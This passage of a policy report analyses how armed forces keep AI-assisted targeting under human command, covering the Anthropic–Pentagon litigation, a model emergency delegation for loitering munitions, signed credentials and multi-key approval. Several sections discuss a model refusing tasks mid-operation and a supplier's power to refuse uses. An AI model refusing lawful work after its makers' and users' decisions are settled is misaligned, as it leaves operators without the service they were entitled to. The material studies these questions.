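| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
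| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, and the court saw no sign of one | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The appeals court held 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even with "noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's lack of access afterwards did not matter, because the training alone could constrain military operations (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s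 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

Neither ruling found that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a war. The appeals court's concern about refusals is more realistic, since a model that refuses requests while the commander is missing would leave her staff without either. The department can test for such refusals before it deploys a model, although it won't find them all. It cannot test for a decision that a company's executives have not made yet, which is the danger with a service like Starlink. The problem is not unique to Anthropic, as the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

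On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

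Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. According to RedState, the company permits it, so he may have been describing older terms.

### Keeping the system usable without its supplier

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that armed forces treat a commercial model as a replaceable part. The state would own the software around it, which assigns tasks to models, applies the rules, keeps the records and requires a person's approval. If a supplier left, the force would switch to another model and keep everything else. Wei and Shu present this as a concept and have not tested it.

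On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. But Kane and Chaudhry warn that its capacity to evaluate the models has not grown to match. Two models can rank the same data differently, so a switch could put different targets at the top of the list even if nobody has changed the commander's priorities. Before it needs to switch, a force should run its spare model on the same data as its main one and find out where they disagree. Somebody with authority should also decide when to switch, because the choice of model can affect what the force attacks.

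A locally held copy of the model protects best against a supplier that withdraws, and the version of Claude that the Pentagon used was nearly one. The copy has to be close to the unit using it, because a brigade whose cable has been cut can't reach a distant data centre. The contract also has to let the force keep using the copy after a dispute with the supplier. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring such rights in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflicted strategy. A local copy will still refuse anything the supplier trained it to refuse, and it gradually becomes outdated.

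Wei and Shu also want the state to control when it upgrades a model, and to be able to return to an earlier version. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's policy of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a commander is killed, the staff should not have to get used to a new model on the same day.

If all the software fails, people have to do the work by hand. They will be much slower, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect staff who rely on AI recommendations to lose some of the skills they would need. A force therefore has to practise without the system, and its commanders have to accept fewer attacks while it is down, which some will find hard after planning for 1,000 targets a day. Wei and Shu call a system that simply stops when its model is unavailable "strategically brittle", though stopping is sometimes the safer choice.

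### Keeping advice from becoming orders

The same proposals help less when a commander is missing. Under one of Wei and Shu's rules, a model's output can never trigger an attack directly. This rule is useful, but the major would not have broken it by forwarding the list, because it only requires that a person approve the attack. It also has to specify who can give that approval, so that the artillery's system rejects a target unless someone with current authority has signed for it.

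Freezing the settings when the commander was lost would have stopped the other major from raising the commander's limit on civilian deaths. A complete freeze would be a mistake, though, because staff need to be able to add a school to the list of places not to attack if they learn it has become a shelter. It would be better to let them tighten the settings but not loosen them. Priorities would still go out of date. A bridge the commander ranked first in the morning may be carrying refugees by the evening, so her settings should expire after a fixed time unless her successor renews them.

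### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for state control on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain what they will be able to do.

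The objection is strongest against exceptions granted by telephone. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer who wanted to use Claude for something Anthropic had banned would have needed permission from an executive whom nobody had appointed to make military decisions. The officer might have needed that permission while his headquarters was under attack and the phones were down. Letting the person at the console take charge raises much the same problem.

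But a supplier's refusal can also be a check on misuse, at a time when automation may be removing soldiers who could have refused. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in leaving such decisions to companies. They also think the Pentagon's inability to evaluate the models adequately weakens its claim to be the sole judge of proper use. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology, which favours the suppliers that impose the fewest limits.

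With eight suppliers, one company's refusal may achieve little beyond delay and publicity. A supplier might also refuse for bad reasons, such as pressure from a foreign customer. Refusals therefore do least harm to command when the company states them before delivery, in terms the armed forces can read and plan around. If the company later finds a fault, such as a tendency to mistake ambulances for troop carriers, it should have a quick way to tell the force, which can then decide whether to stop using the model.

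This arrangement has a serious drawback. If a government used a locally held model to plan a massacre, the company that made the model could tell the public what it knew and refuse to supply the next version, but it could not stop the copy already in use. Only people inside the armed forces, or a court or legislature they still obeyed, could do that.

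## What must an emergency delegation say, and how can it be enforced?

The brigade commander in the hypothetical case could have prevented much of the confusion by signing a one-page contingency delegation before launch. It would name who may decide if nobody can reach her and limit what that person may do. Software could keep enforcing some of those limits after a missile had destroyed her headquarters, but others would depend on people.

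### The terms and the failures they prevent

| Term | What it settles | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Which posts receive the authority, and in what order | Two people claim it, or the only person named is dead |
| Trigger | Which events bring the delegation into force | A deputy takes over after ten minutes of static |
| Proof | What evidence the recipient needs, and from whom | An enemy sets off the delegation with a jammer or a forged message |
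| Permitted actions | Whether the recipient may stop, recall, attack or change settings | Someone reads permission to run the system as permission to attack with it |
| Targets | What the recipient may attack | A cut-off unit hits a country or a ship its leaders would have spared |
| Area | Where attacks may happen | A weapon follows a ship into waters nobody has checked |
| Duration | How long the authority lasts | Attacks continue after the commander's information has gone out of date |
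| Number of attacks | How many weapons the recipient may use | One mistake repeats itself until the weapons run out |
| Prohibitions | What stays forbidden even if every other term is met | A permitted target turns up beside a ferry |
| Subdelegation | Whether the recipient may pass the authority on | Authority spreads to people the commander never considered |
| Expiry | Which events end the authority early | The recipient keeps giving orders after the commander returns |
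| Record | What people must write down, and where they keep it | Nobody can establish later who approved an attack |

An emergency delegation should name a post rather than a person, because people go on leave, change jobs and die. But a delegation to "the operations officer" also empowers a replacement who arrived last week and has never seen the munition. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the military to train and certify the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons. A delegation could require that certification and pass the authority to the next post on the list if the holder doesn't have it.

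The rank of the person who normally approves attacks also matters. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for the defence secretary or a regional commander, because that would turn a tactical weapon into a strategic one. He suggests that a division or joint task force could control the most controversial weapons, such as those hunting deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could control others. His concern is keeping the weapons useful, but approval at lower levels also helps when the chain of command is disrupted. If only a very senior officer can approve an attack, a single broken link leaves everyone below it with nobody to ask, and the emergency delegation has to cover a much larger gap.

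A delegation can list what the recipient may attack or what he may not. Deveraux prefers explicit prohibitions because they leave commanders free to judge each situation. He thinks the weapons would be much less useful if they could attack only easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. His preference is reasonable for a commander with a working staff and up-to-date intelligence. A commander who has just lost both knows far less, so an emergency delegation should list permitted targets and forbid everything else. It still needs explicit prohibitions, since a permitted target can appear in a place where it should not be attacked.

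The delegation should also state how sure the recipient must be about a target. Deveraux argues that troops about to lose their position need less certainty than planners do when civilians may be nearby, and he points out that this applies to ordinary artillery too. But losing a headquarters makes almost any situation feel desperate, so if the commander leaves the standard open, the recipient will probably lower it.

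Limits on area and duration have a long history in American weapons. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, a small munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the area or the search time grew. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The brigade's 10 by 15 km of sea is about 58 square miles, almost as large as the LOCAAS search area that worried Pentagon leaders.

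The area's size is only part of the risk. CNAS also describes CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. It needed no human after activation, but it posed extremely little danger to civilians because it ignored surface ships and there was nothing civilian at that depth. A commander choosing an area should therefore first consider who else uses it, then its size.

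The limit on the number of attacks restricts how often the software can repeat an error that the other limits don't prevent. If software mistakes a ferry for a warship, it will probably make the same mistake about the next ferry on the route, even in the right area and at a permitted time. If 20 munitions are available, a cap of four doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it keeps the other 16 from being used to repeat it.

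A commander who signs an emergency delegation remains responsible. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function. That officer may delegate authority through the chain of command, but the delegation must be documented and the officer remains accountable. The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves from purchase into service, and may be an equipment manager who has no part in the battle. An order should therefore name both that officer and the commander who approved the mission, so that if the commander is killed, the officer can still answer for the condition in which she received the weapon.

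### A one-page delegation for the twenty munitions

Suppose the munitions launch at 06:00, the captain is the brigade's operations officer, and a fires officer works at a battalion command post some distance from headquarters. The sergeant is the console operator. The commander could have signed the delegation below. Any numbers in it that don't come from the original case are invented.

1. The brigade commander has approved attacks by 20 loitering munitions on two listed classes of enemy warship, in a marked area of 10 by 15 km, from 06:00 to 12:00. Nothing below extends those limits.
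2. If the commander is lost, authority to approve attacks goes to the brigade operations officer. If that officer is out of reach or lacks a current certificate on the munition, it goes to the battalion fires officer. Each must prove his or her identity with a valid code. Nobody else receives this authority, whatever their rank or access.
3. If the console operator cannot reach the commander by radio or satellite for 10 minutes, the operator stops new attacks and contacts the recipients.
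4. A recipient may approve attacks only after those 10 minutes have passed and division headquarters has confirmed, with a valid code, that brigade headquarters is out of action.
5. The recipient approves each attack separately, after looking at pictures less than two minutes old. The limit is four munitions and two ships in total.
6. No attack may go ahead if another vessel is within 300 metres of the target, or if there is doubt about the target's class. Nobody may widen the area, the target list or the software limits.
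7. The console operator may stop, recall or ditch any munition without waiting for a recipient, must do so if an attack would break clause 6, and must report it.
8. A recipient may not pass on the authority to attack. An operator going off shift may pass on clause 7 to the next trained operator.
9. A munition that loses contact with the console starts no new attack. It circles for 20 minutes and then ditches at a marked point.
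10. A recipient's authority ends after 90 minutes, at 12:00, or when the commander or her successor takes back control, whichever comes first. Her death does not end it sooner.
11. The recipient records the proof of the trigger, the pictures and each decision, and sends a copy to division. The commander remains accountable for this delegation, and each recipient answers for the attacks he or she approves.

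Under this page, the captain would still succeed to command of the brigade, and the fires officer would receive only one power over one group of weapons.

The draft settles most of the questions that the Army's rules left open. The missile hits at 07:00, and by 07:10 the sergeant has stopped new attacks. The captain is out of contact, so the fires officer receives the authority once division confirms the strike. If division confirms it at 07:25, he holds the authority until 08:55. When the warship arrives at 08:30 with a fishing boat alongside, clause 6 forbids an attack and clause 7 requires the sergeant to prevent one. The colonel's rank and the contractor's password give them no authority. Once the captain regains contact after 09:00 and proves who he is, he can approve attacks as the new commander until 12:00.

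### Testing the draft

Now suppose the commander is alive, but the enemy jams her links and uses a stolen code to send the fires officer a fake message from division saying the commander's headquarters is gone. Every condition in clause 4 seems to be met.

The enemy gains little at first. The fires officer can use four munitions, but only against ships the commander had already approved as targets. If the enemy had only jammed the links, attacks would have paused, which may well have been the aim, and the draft accepts that drawback.

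The false trigger becomes more serious if the commander knows something the fires officer doesn't. For example, a ceasefire might begin at 07:20. The commander would call off the attacks, but her links are down, so the fires officer sinks a warship at 07:40. The draft doesn't prevent this. It needs another sentence requiring the recipient to ask whether any ceasefire or order to stop is in force, and to wait for an answer before the first attack. The answer should come by a different route from the report, because otherwise someone using the same stolen code could fake both.

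Suppose a small enemy boat of an unlisted type starts laying mines inside the area. The fires officer can watch it and ask division to send something else, but he may not attack it, even though friendly ships could later hit the mines. The commander might have listed minelayers if she had thought of them. Limiting the officer to listed targets is still better than letting him guess, because he would have to guess about every other unlisted vessel too.

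A more difficult case is a warship of a listed class that is towing a disabled ferry on a 400-metre line. The warship is in the area, its class is certain and the ferry is more than 300 metres away, so no clause forbids attacking the warship. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for building legal limits into AI systems, acknowledges that any rule written beforehand fails to restrain conduct its drafter left out. Its example is a business agent that stays within its spending limit, deals only with approved customers and still misleads them about prices.

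The fires officer would probably see the tow line in the pictures and hold fire. This is the main reason for clause 5. The draft should add that meeting its terms permits an attack but never requires one. The officer also has the ordinary legal duty to weigh the harm to the ferry's passengers. A munition that had lost contact but still had permission to attack would apply only the 300-metre rule.

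The record of advance directives in medicine is a warning for emergency delegations. Kate Devitt, whose proposal for advance control directives Hepworth and colleagues mention, reviewed 40 years of experience with the instructions patients leave for their doctors. She found some successes, such as with dementia patients, but also much evidence that the instructions fail to change the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt thinks machines may be easier to plan for than patients, since designers can limit what a machine does and it won't change its mind. But war is hardly more predictable than a hospital ward, and the enemy will look for gaps in the plan.

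Her main remedy is for commanders to rehearse simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, slowing fast events down and speeding slow ones up until a person could follow them. A directive also deserves less weight if the commander signed it on partial information, just as a patient's consent does. A morning spent rehearsing unusual situations might have exposed the ceasefire problem before launch, though there would always be other unforeseen cases like the tow line.

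The medical comparison suggests that an emergency delegation also needs a surrogate. Patients often have one, a trusted person who applies their wishes to circumstances they didn't foresee. The fires officer can do that job and a munition can't, so the draft gives him the decision whenever anyone can reach him.

### Which policies and proposals deal with disruption?

| Source | What it offers an emergency delegation | If the commander is lost | If contact with the system is lost |
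|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Department of Defence | Documented delegation that leaves accountability in place | No provision | Only a general requirement to provide for failure |
| Deveraux | Certification, authority, restrictions and accountability | Not among his four pillars | A limit on time without human contact |
| Devitt | Detailed instructions prepared before launch | No successor in the suggested contents | The main purpose of the proposal |
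| UN expert group | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | A general requirement for a responsible chain of command | No specific rule |
| Blycha and colleagues | Technical enforcement | Authority runs out, but nobody new receives it | Checks on the device, and authority that lapses at set limits |

None of these sources fully answers the question. Those that deal with lost contact mostly assume that a commander is still alive and waiting for the link to return. An armed force would have to combine these sources with its own rules of succession.

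Deveraux's planning checklist comes closest to a practical form that staff could fill in. It covers flight paths, engagement areas, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase of an operation. It also includes the tactical reason for using such a weapon, such as poor communications. He would count a lawful planning process by a certified staff as enough human judgement to launch. That judgement is real, but it is made during planning. If a missile then kills the planners, the limit on time without contact prevents the weapon from relying on their judgement for too long.

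Deveraux also reads US policy more strictly than its wording supports. He says an American weapon that cannot get new guidance when it needs it must destroy itself or return to base, but the 2023 directive requires only that the weapon end the engagement. After that, a munition may still be circling with a warhead, so the delegation has to state where the munition goes next, as clause 9 does.

Devitt goes further into the weapon itself. The suggested contents of an advance control directive include:

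- what the system can do, and where it is vulnerable;
- the conditions and types of mission it is approved for;
- the law that applies, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which behaviour, including people nearby who may have to intervene;
- safety procedures, recovery of a damaged system, and records for later review.

It is useful to include the commander's attitude to risk, because it helps a recipient interpret the rest of the delegation. The draft for the brigade could state that the commander would rather lose all 20 munitions than hit one civilian boat. Australia has not committed to the idea, and Devitt leaves each country to set the specific legal requirements.

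International texts supply general limits. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Deveraux). Blycha and colleagues add that the states also affirmed the need for a responsible chain of human command and control. In its 2023 report, the group called for limits on targets and on "the duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation", along with training for operators. These correspond to four terms in the table at the start of this section.

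The texts are not binding, and states would find it hard to agree on the wording of a treaty. Some delegates have called both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" too vague. In 2024 Russia rejected the first phrase, saying it had no general relation to law. The UN Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but the September agreement that Outlook India reported concerned basic elements of a definition. A binding limit on how long weapons may run would still help, because no army could lawfully leave them running indefinitely after losing its commanders, but it would not settle who decides during the permitted hours.

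### Making the limits hold

A signed delegation restrains only people who read and obey it, so to restrain the munitions, engineers have to turn some of its terms into checks that the weapon performs itself. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, proposed by Blycha and colleagues, includes most of the techniques this would need. It remains a proposal, with simulation results, a formal specification, and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat it still to come. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

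The basic technique is an authenticated order. An officer's device signs the order with a secret key, and the munition checks the signature with a matching public key that the crew loaded before launch. If anyone alters a single digit of the coordinates, the check fails. The munition already holds the public key, so it can check the order without contacting headquarters. Each order also needs a time or a serial number. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine permission to attack when it is sent at 06:30 and transmit it again at 09:00.

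A valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key. That person could be the fires officer, a thief, or the fires officer acting under duress.

Authority can also be given an end date. A credential is a signed statement of what its holder may do and until when. Blycha and colleagues point out that a system that hasn't received notice of a credential's cancellation will keep accepting it until it expires. The expiry time therefore limits how long anyone can misuse a cancelled credential. With a six-hour credential, the brigade's munitions could attack for five hours after the commander's death. If she had to renew it every 30 minutes, they would stop within half an hour, even if the sergeant had not noticed a problem. But an enemy could also stop them by blocking the renewals for 30 minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore suit weapons whose failure to attack is tolerable, but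 make much less sense for a ship's last defence against missiles.

The fires officer also needs a credential, which the commander can't send after she dies. She could sign it before launch and leave it inactive until division adds a second signature. Division's confirmation under clause 4 would then activate his authority, and he would be unable to use the munitions before that. Coded locks on nuclear weapons similarly separate possession from the ability to use them.

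Permissions should also narrow each time someone passes them down. The commander's credential covers 20 munitions for six hours. The one she signs for the fires officer covers four munitions for 90 minutes, and the sergeant's allows him only to stop, recall or ditch. In the architecture, each credential must stay within the limits of the one it came from, so nobody can delegate more authority than they hold. Similarly, any machine-learning component may reduce what a system can do or request another approval, but it may not add permissions.

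A limit on total attacks is hard to enforce when munitions can't communicate. Suppose each of the 20 munitions carries the rule "no more than four attacks in total" and they all lose contact with one another. Each can count only its own attack, so all 20 could strike without any of them detecting a violation. Clause 9 avoids this by stopping new attacks when the link fails. A commander who wanted to allow some attacks without a link would have to authorize four particular munitions and withhold permission from the other 16.

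Blycha and colleagues illustrate local checks with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, the drone receives four rules on a dedicated chip. The chip tests each manoeuvre against these rules and blocks any that breaks them, with or without a communications link. Two more rules run on the control plane, the central service that issues and withdraws authority. When contact returns, the drone sends its records and receives any cancellation. Its authority ends at the limits in the mission plan if contact doesn't return.

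A munition could check several of the brigade's terms in this way, including the time, its own position, the credential and whether a ship resembles a listed class. It could try to measure the distance to other vessels. It could not determine whether headquarters was out of action or a ceasefire had begun, and it would probably not interpret a tow line correctly. If jamming of satellite navigation made its position uncertain, it should treat the area check as failed. The architecture normally refers difficult cases to a person, but a weapon out of contact cannot do this, so its default has to be not to attack.

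Blycha and colleagues say the scheme still needs to specify, among other things, how a device should behave when it can't reach the control plane and how long its last instructions should remain valid. A disrupted force would need these parts most, and they are the least developed. Blycha and colleagues also recognise the danger of a control-plane operator who is malicious or unavailable. If the control plane was in the brigade's headquarters, the missile destroyed it. If the contractor's company runs it, the contractor may be able to issue credentials that the commander never approved. Officers should therefore keep the keys used to sign permission to attack, and a second set should be somewhere the same missile can't reach.

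### How many people should have to approve?

Requiring several approvals makes it harder for one thief or traitor to use the weapons, but easier for an enemy to stop anyone from using them. To calculate this trade-off, suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 30% chance of being out of reach and a 2% chance of being compromised, meaning that an enemy controls the person or the key. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes at first that each holder's risks are independent of the other holders'.

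If two approvals are required, the system fails when fewer than two of the five holders are reachable. With a 70% chance of reaching each holder, the chance of reaching none is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and the chance of reaching exactly one is 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or 2.84%. The chance of reaching at least two is therefore 96.9%. The same method gives the chance that an enemy has enough keys. The last two columns drop the assumption of independence, first by letting one strike kill two of the five holders, and then by adding a 1% chance that a single hack compromises all five.

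| Approvals required | Enough holders reachable | Enough holders compromised | Reachable after a strike kills two | Compromised if one hack could take all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 9.6% | 97.3% | 10.5% |
| Two | 96.9% | 0.38% | 78.4% | 1.4% |
| Three | 83.7% | 0.008% | 34.3% | 1.0% |

If the holders are independent, requiring two approvals looks like a good tradeoff. Compared with requiring one, it makes a takeover 25 times less likely and reduces availability by less than three percentage points. Requiring three makes a takeover about 50 times less likely than requiring two, but the weapons are then unusable about one time in six.

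After the strike, a requirement for three approvals can be met only about a third of the time, because all three survivors must be reachable. The post-strike column is probably the more relevant one, since nobody uses an emergency delegation until something has gone wrong. If all five holders worked in the same headquarters, a single missile could reduce every availability figure to zero.

The possible hack removes most of the benefit of the third approval key. Adding that key cuts the risk from 0.38% to 0.008% if no hack is possible, but only from 1.4% to 1.0% if one is, because an attacker who can break one key can break them all. Blycha and colleagues note more generally that adding safeguards multiplies protection only if they fail independently. They would spread safeguards across different mechanisms and organisations, and could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal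 officer for some kinds of attack.

Separate buildings, networks and equipment would reduce the shared risk, but the holders can also all make the same mistake. If all five believe the same forged video of their general, each will approve in good faith, even though no key has been compromised. At least one holder should have a different source of information.

The number of approvals can vary with the action. One person should be enough to recall a munition over the sea, but switching off a city's missile defence should require more. For attacks within the commander's limits, the brigade's draft requires approval from two parties, the fires officer and division. Adding another would be hard to justify if it worked only a third of the time after a strike. If a force ever allowed someone to widen the target area in an emergency, it could reasonably require three approvals, because without them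 the commander's original limits would remain in force.

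## How does emergency authority end, and who reviews its use?

An emergency delegation needs a procedure for returning command as well as an expiry time. When the captain in the hypothetical case comes back on the radio, the fires officer may be about to approve an attack, and some of the munitions may be out of contact. The captain has to prove who he is, find out what the others did in his absence and account for every weapon. Afterwards, people who took no part in these decisions should review the delegation, the decision to invoke it and each attack.

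### The captain comes back at 08:40

Suppose the captain regains contact at 08:40, in the third hour of the mission and 15 minutes before the fires officer's authority runs out. Under the draft delegation, the sergeant stopped new attacks at 07:10. The fires officer later approved one attack, in which two munitions sank a warship. At 08:30 the sergeant turned a munition away from a second warship because a fishing boat was alongside the ship. Two other munitions lost contact with his console at about the same time.

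| Time | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | The sergeant holds all new attacks and asks the captain for a valid code. | An enemy could imitate the captain's voice. |
| 08:42 | Division confirms by another route that the commander is dead. | The code identifies the captain but doesn't establish that her post is vacant. |
| 08:43 | The fires officer reports the attack he approved and whether any ceasefire is in force. The sergeant reports the fishing boat and the missing munitions. | The captain's information is more than an hour and a half old. |
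| 08:46 | The captain announces that he is taking command, and everyone logs the time. | Only one person should be able to approve attacks at any moment. |
| 08:47 | Division cancels the fires officer's credential, and the sergeant checks that the 16 munitions in contact have received the cancellation. | The credential would otherwise work until 08:55. |
| 08:50 | The two missing munitions should ditch at their marked point. The sergeant warns ships nearby. | They may still carry live warheads. |

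The missing munitions can't receive the cancellation, but their instructions already forbid new attacks. Nobody has seen them ditch, so the captain should list them as missing until someone finds wreckage or picks up a signal.

This handover stops attacks for six minutes. A missile-defence battery can't pause for that long, so the outgoing officer should keep the authority to fire until the incoming one has finished his checks.

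If the commander is alive but cut off, the captain is only the first person on the list of recipients, not her successor, and the draft doesn't specify whether his return ends the fires officer's authority. The draft should let him take over through the same handover, but only for the remaining time and munitions.

### Two orders at once

At 08:47 the captain orders a hold. A minute later the sergeant receives the fires officer's approval to attack, which jamming had delayed.

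Under the *QR&O*, the Canadian government's regulations for its armed forces, someone who receives a lawful order that conflicts with an earlier one must point this out to the superior who gave the later order. If that superior insists, the person must obey the later order. *1021. Authority Over Subordinates*, a US Navy training text, gives enlisted sailors the same rule and adds that they must tell the first superior what happened as soon as practicable.

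The rule works when the second superior can learn about the first order and reconsider. When the link is bad, the last order to arrive may not be the last one given, and a forger can always send a later one. Applied mechanically, the rule would require the sergeant to attack. He shouldn't, because the fires officer's authority ended at 08:46 and the rule covers only lawful orders. If he can't reach either officer to resolve the conflict, an order to hold should take precedence over an order to attack, except where holding would leave people undefended.

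American case law gives the sergeant some protection. In 1969 an Army court held that prosecutors cannot charge a soldier with disobedience for choosing between two orders when he could not obey both. The court in *United States v. Hill* quoted that ruling but upheld a sailor's guilty pleas to two offences despite his argument that his duties had conflicted. The sergeant should therefore record the conflict when it happens.

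The captain also has to decide which of the dead commander's orders to keep. The Army's succession rules imply that her orders stay in force, and *MCM Article 92*, from an older copy of the US Manual for Courts-Martial, makes this explicit for general orders. Her approval for one mission may not count as a general order, but the captain would be wise to treat it as still in force and state any changes he makes.

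### What the captain needs to judge the machines

Knowing who is in command doesn't tell the captain whether the munitions are about to do something foolish. He needs to see:

- what each munition may do at that moment;
- which ships the software has marked as targets, on what evidence, and how old the pictures are;
- what the software cannot know, such as a ceasefire;
- how long he has before something irreversible happens.

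A screen reading "target confirmed, 94%" gives him very little of this.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, then a law student, argue that autonomous weapons need built-in ways for commanders to step back in. They expect people to hesitate to intervene, because armed forces will have bought these weapons for being faster and more accurate than people. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of an incoming missile strike, though his computers rated it as highly reliable. He could lawfully have passed on the warning, but he considered information that the computers lacked.

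Jensen and Sharp would not hold someone responsible for an intervention that was justifiable in the circumstances, even if it turned out badly. Someone who intervened without good reason and made things worse should be held responsible. This is fair, but if the captain can be held responsible only for intervening, he will be safest leaving the machines alone. Reviewers should therefore examine decisions not to intervene too. They should also be more forgiving of a mistaken recall than of a mistaken attack, at least where the weapon wasn't defending anyone.

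### Three reviews

| | The delegation, before launch | The decision to invoke it | Each use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the terms clear, lawful and narrow enough? | Did the evidence meet the trigger? | Was the attack within the terms and the law? |
| Who is independent enough | A lawyer and an experienced operator from outside the brigade | An officer from above division | Investigators from outside the commands that planned or approved the attack |
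| Records | The draft, rehearsal notes, test results and software version | Radio logs, coded messages and their times of arrival | Pictures, the software's classification, the approval and the result |
| If something is wrong | The commander narrows the terms or doesn't sign | The force cancels the delegation, repairs the trigger and disciplines anyone who faked or ignored evidence | Discipline or prosecution, help for victims, and a halt to similar attacks until the force knows the cause |

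Division would normally investigate a brigade, but it can't credibly do so here because it would be judging its own confirmation that the brigade's headquarters was out of action.

The answers can also differ. If an enemy forged the message from division, the conditions for invoking the delegation were never met, but the fires officer's attack on an enemy warship may still have been lawful. Even a valid invocation would not excuse sinking a ferry.

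A review before every launch may be too slow for a brigade in combat. Reviewers could approve a standard form in advance and then check only what the commander changes for a particular mission. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for lawfulness, and an article on The Cove raises the question of whether decision-support systems need another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. Reviewers should probably re-examine an emergency delegation after any such change, since its limits depend on how well a particular version of the software recognises ships.

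An independent review is hardest to arrange after a disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Central Command carried out the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, and that its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation. The chain of command was intact, so the case is evidence about reviews, not emergency authority. Unnamed officials said the inquiry had found serious failings on the U.S. side. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one.

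An internal inquiry can be frank, and its investigators can read classified records that outsiders can't. But the Pentagon controls what the public learns and what happens to those responsible. United Nations investigators independently concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. A better arrangement might let insiders collect the evidence and require them to give all of it to a body outside the command.

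### Honest mistakes and later approval

A reviewer should judge the fires officer on what he knew, and could have found out, at the time. If he checked division's code but the enemy had stolen it, he made an honest mistake. He was at fault if he skipped the check, even if the message was genuine. The review shouldn't end just because nobody broke the rules, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules and still killed two airmen.

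Suppose the warship was about to leave the area, so the fires officer approved the attack using pictures three minutes old, although the draft requires them to be less than two minutes old. The captain says afterwards that he would have done the same. Adopting an unauthorised act afterwards is called ratification. It can help the fires officer with his own army, because his new commander accepts the exception as sensible.

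The captain can ratify only what a commander could lawfully have approved beforehand, so he can't ratify an unlawful attack on a ferry. Ratifying one attack doesn't loosen the two-minute rule for the next. Someone else should do the review, because the captain may want to protect an officer who sank a warship or disown one who hit a fishing boat.

The greater danger is that superiors will ratify any breach that turns out well, which would teach officers to gamble. Refusing all ratification would avoid that, but it would also punish sensible exceptions and give officers a reason to hide them. A reasonable compromise is to let a superior's approval reduce the penalty, but still record and review the breach.

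### Keeping records under fire

A record is of little use if the people who need it can't find it. In 2019, an American analyst reportedly noticed changes to the site in Minab but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised people be able to reconstruct what an autonomous agent did, including the plans it rejected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that logs link a model's outputs to the decisions they influenced, so that reviewers can see how far people relied on those outputs. Such logs would have been useful for Minab. But *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys existing log formats and finds none that combines the context and logic of a decision with data quality,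 human overrides and timing. The last two papers concern civilian systems, and a military log would also have to survive the loss of a headquarters.

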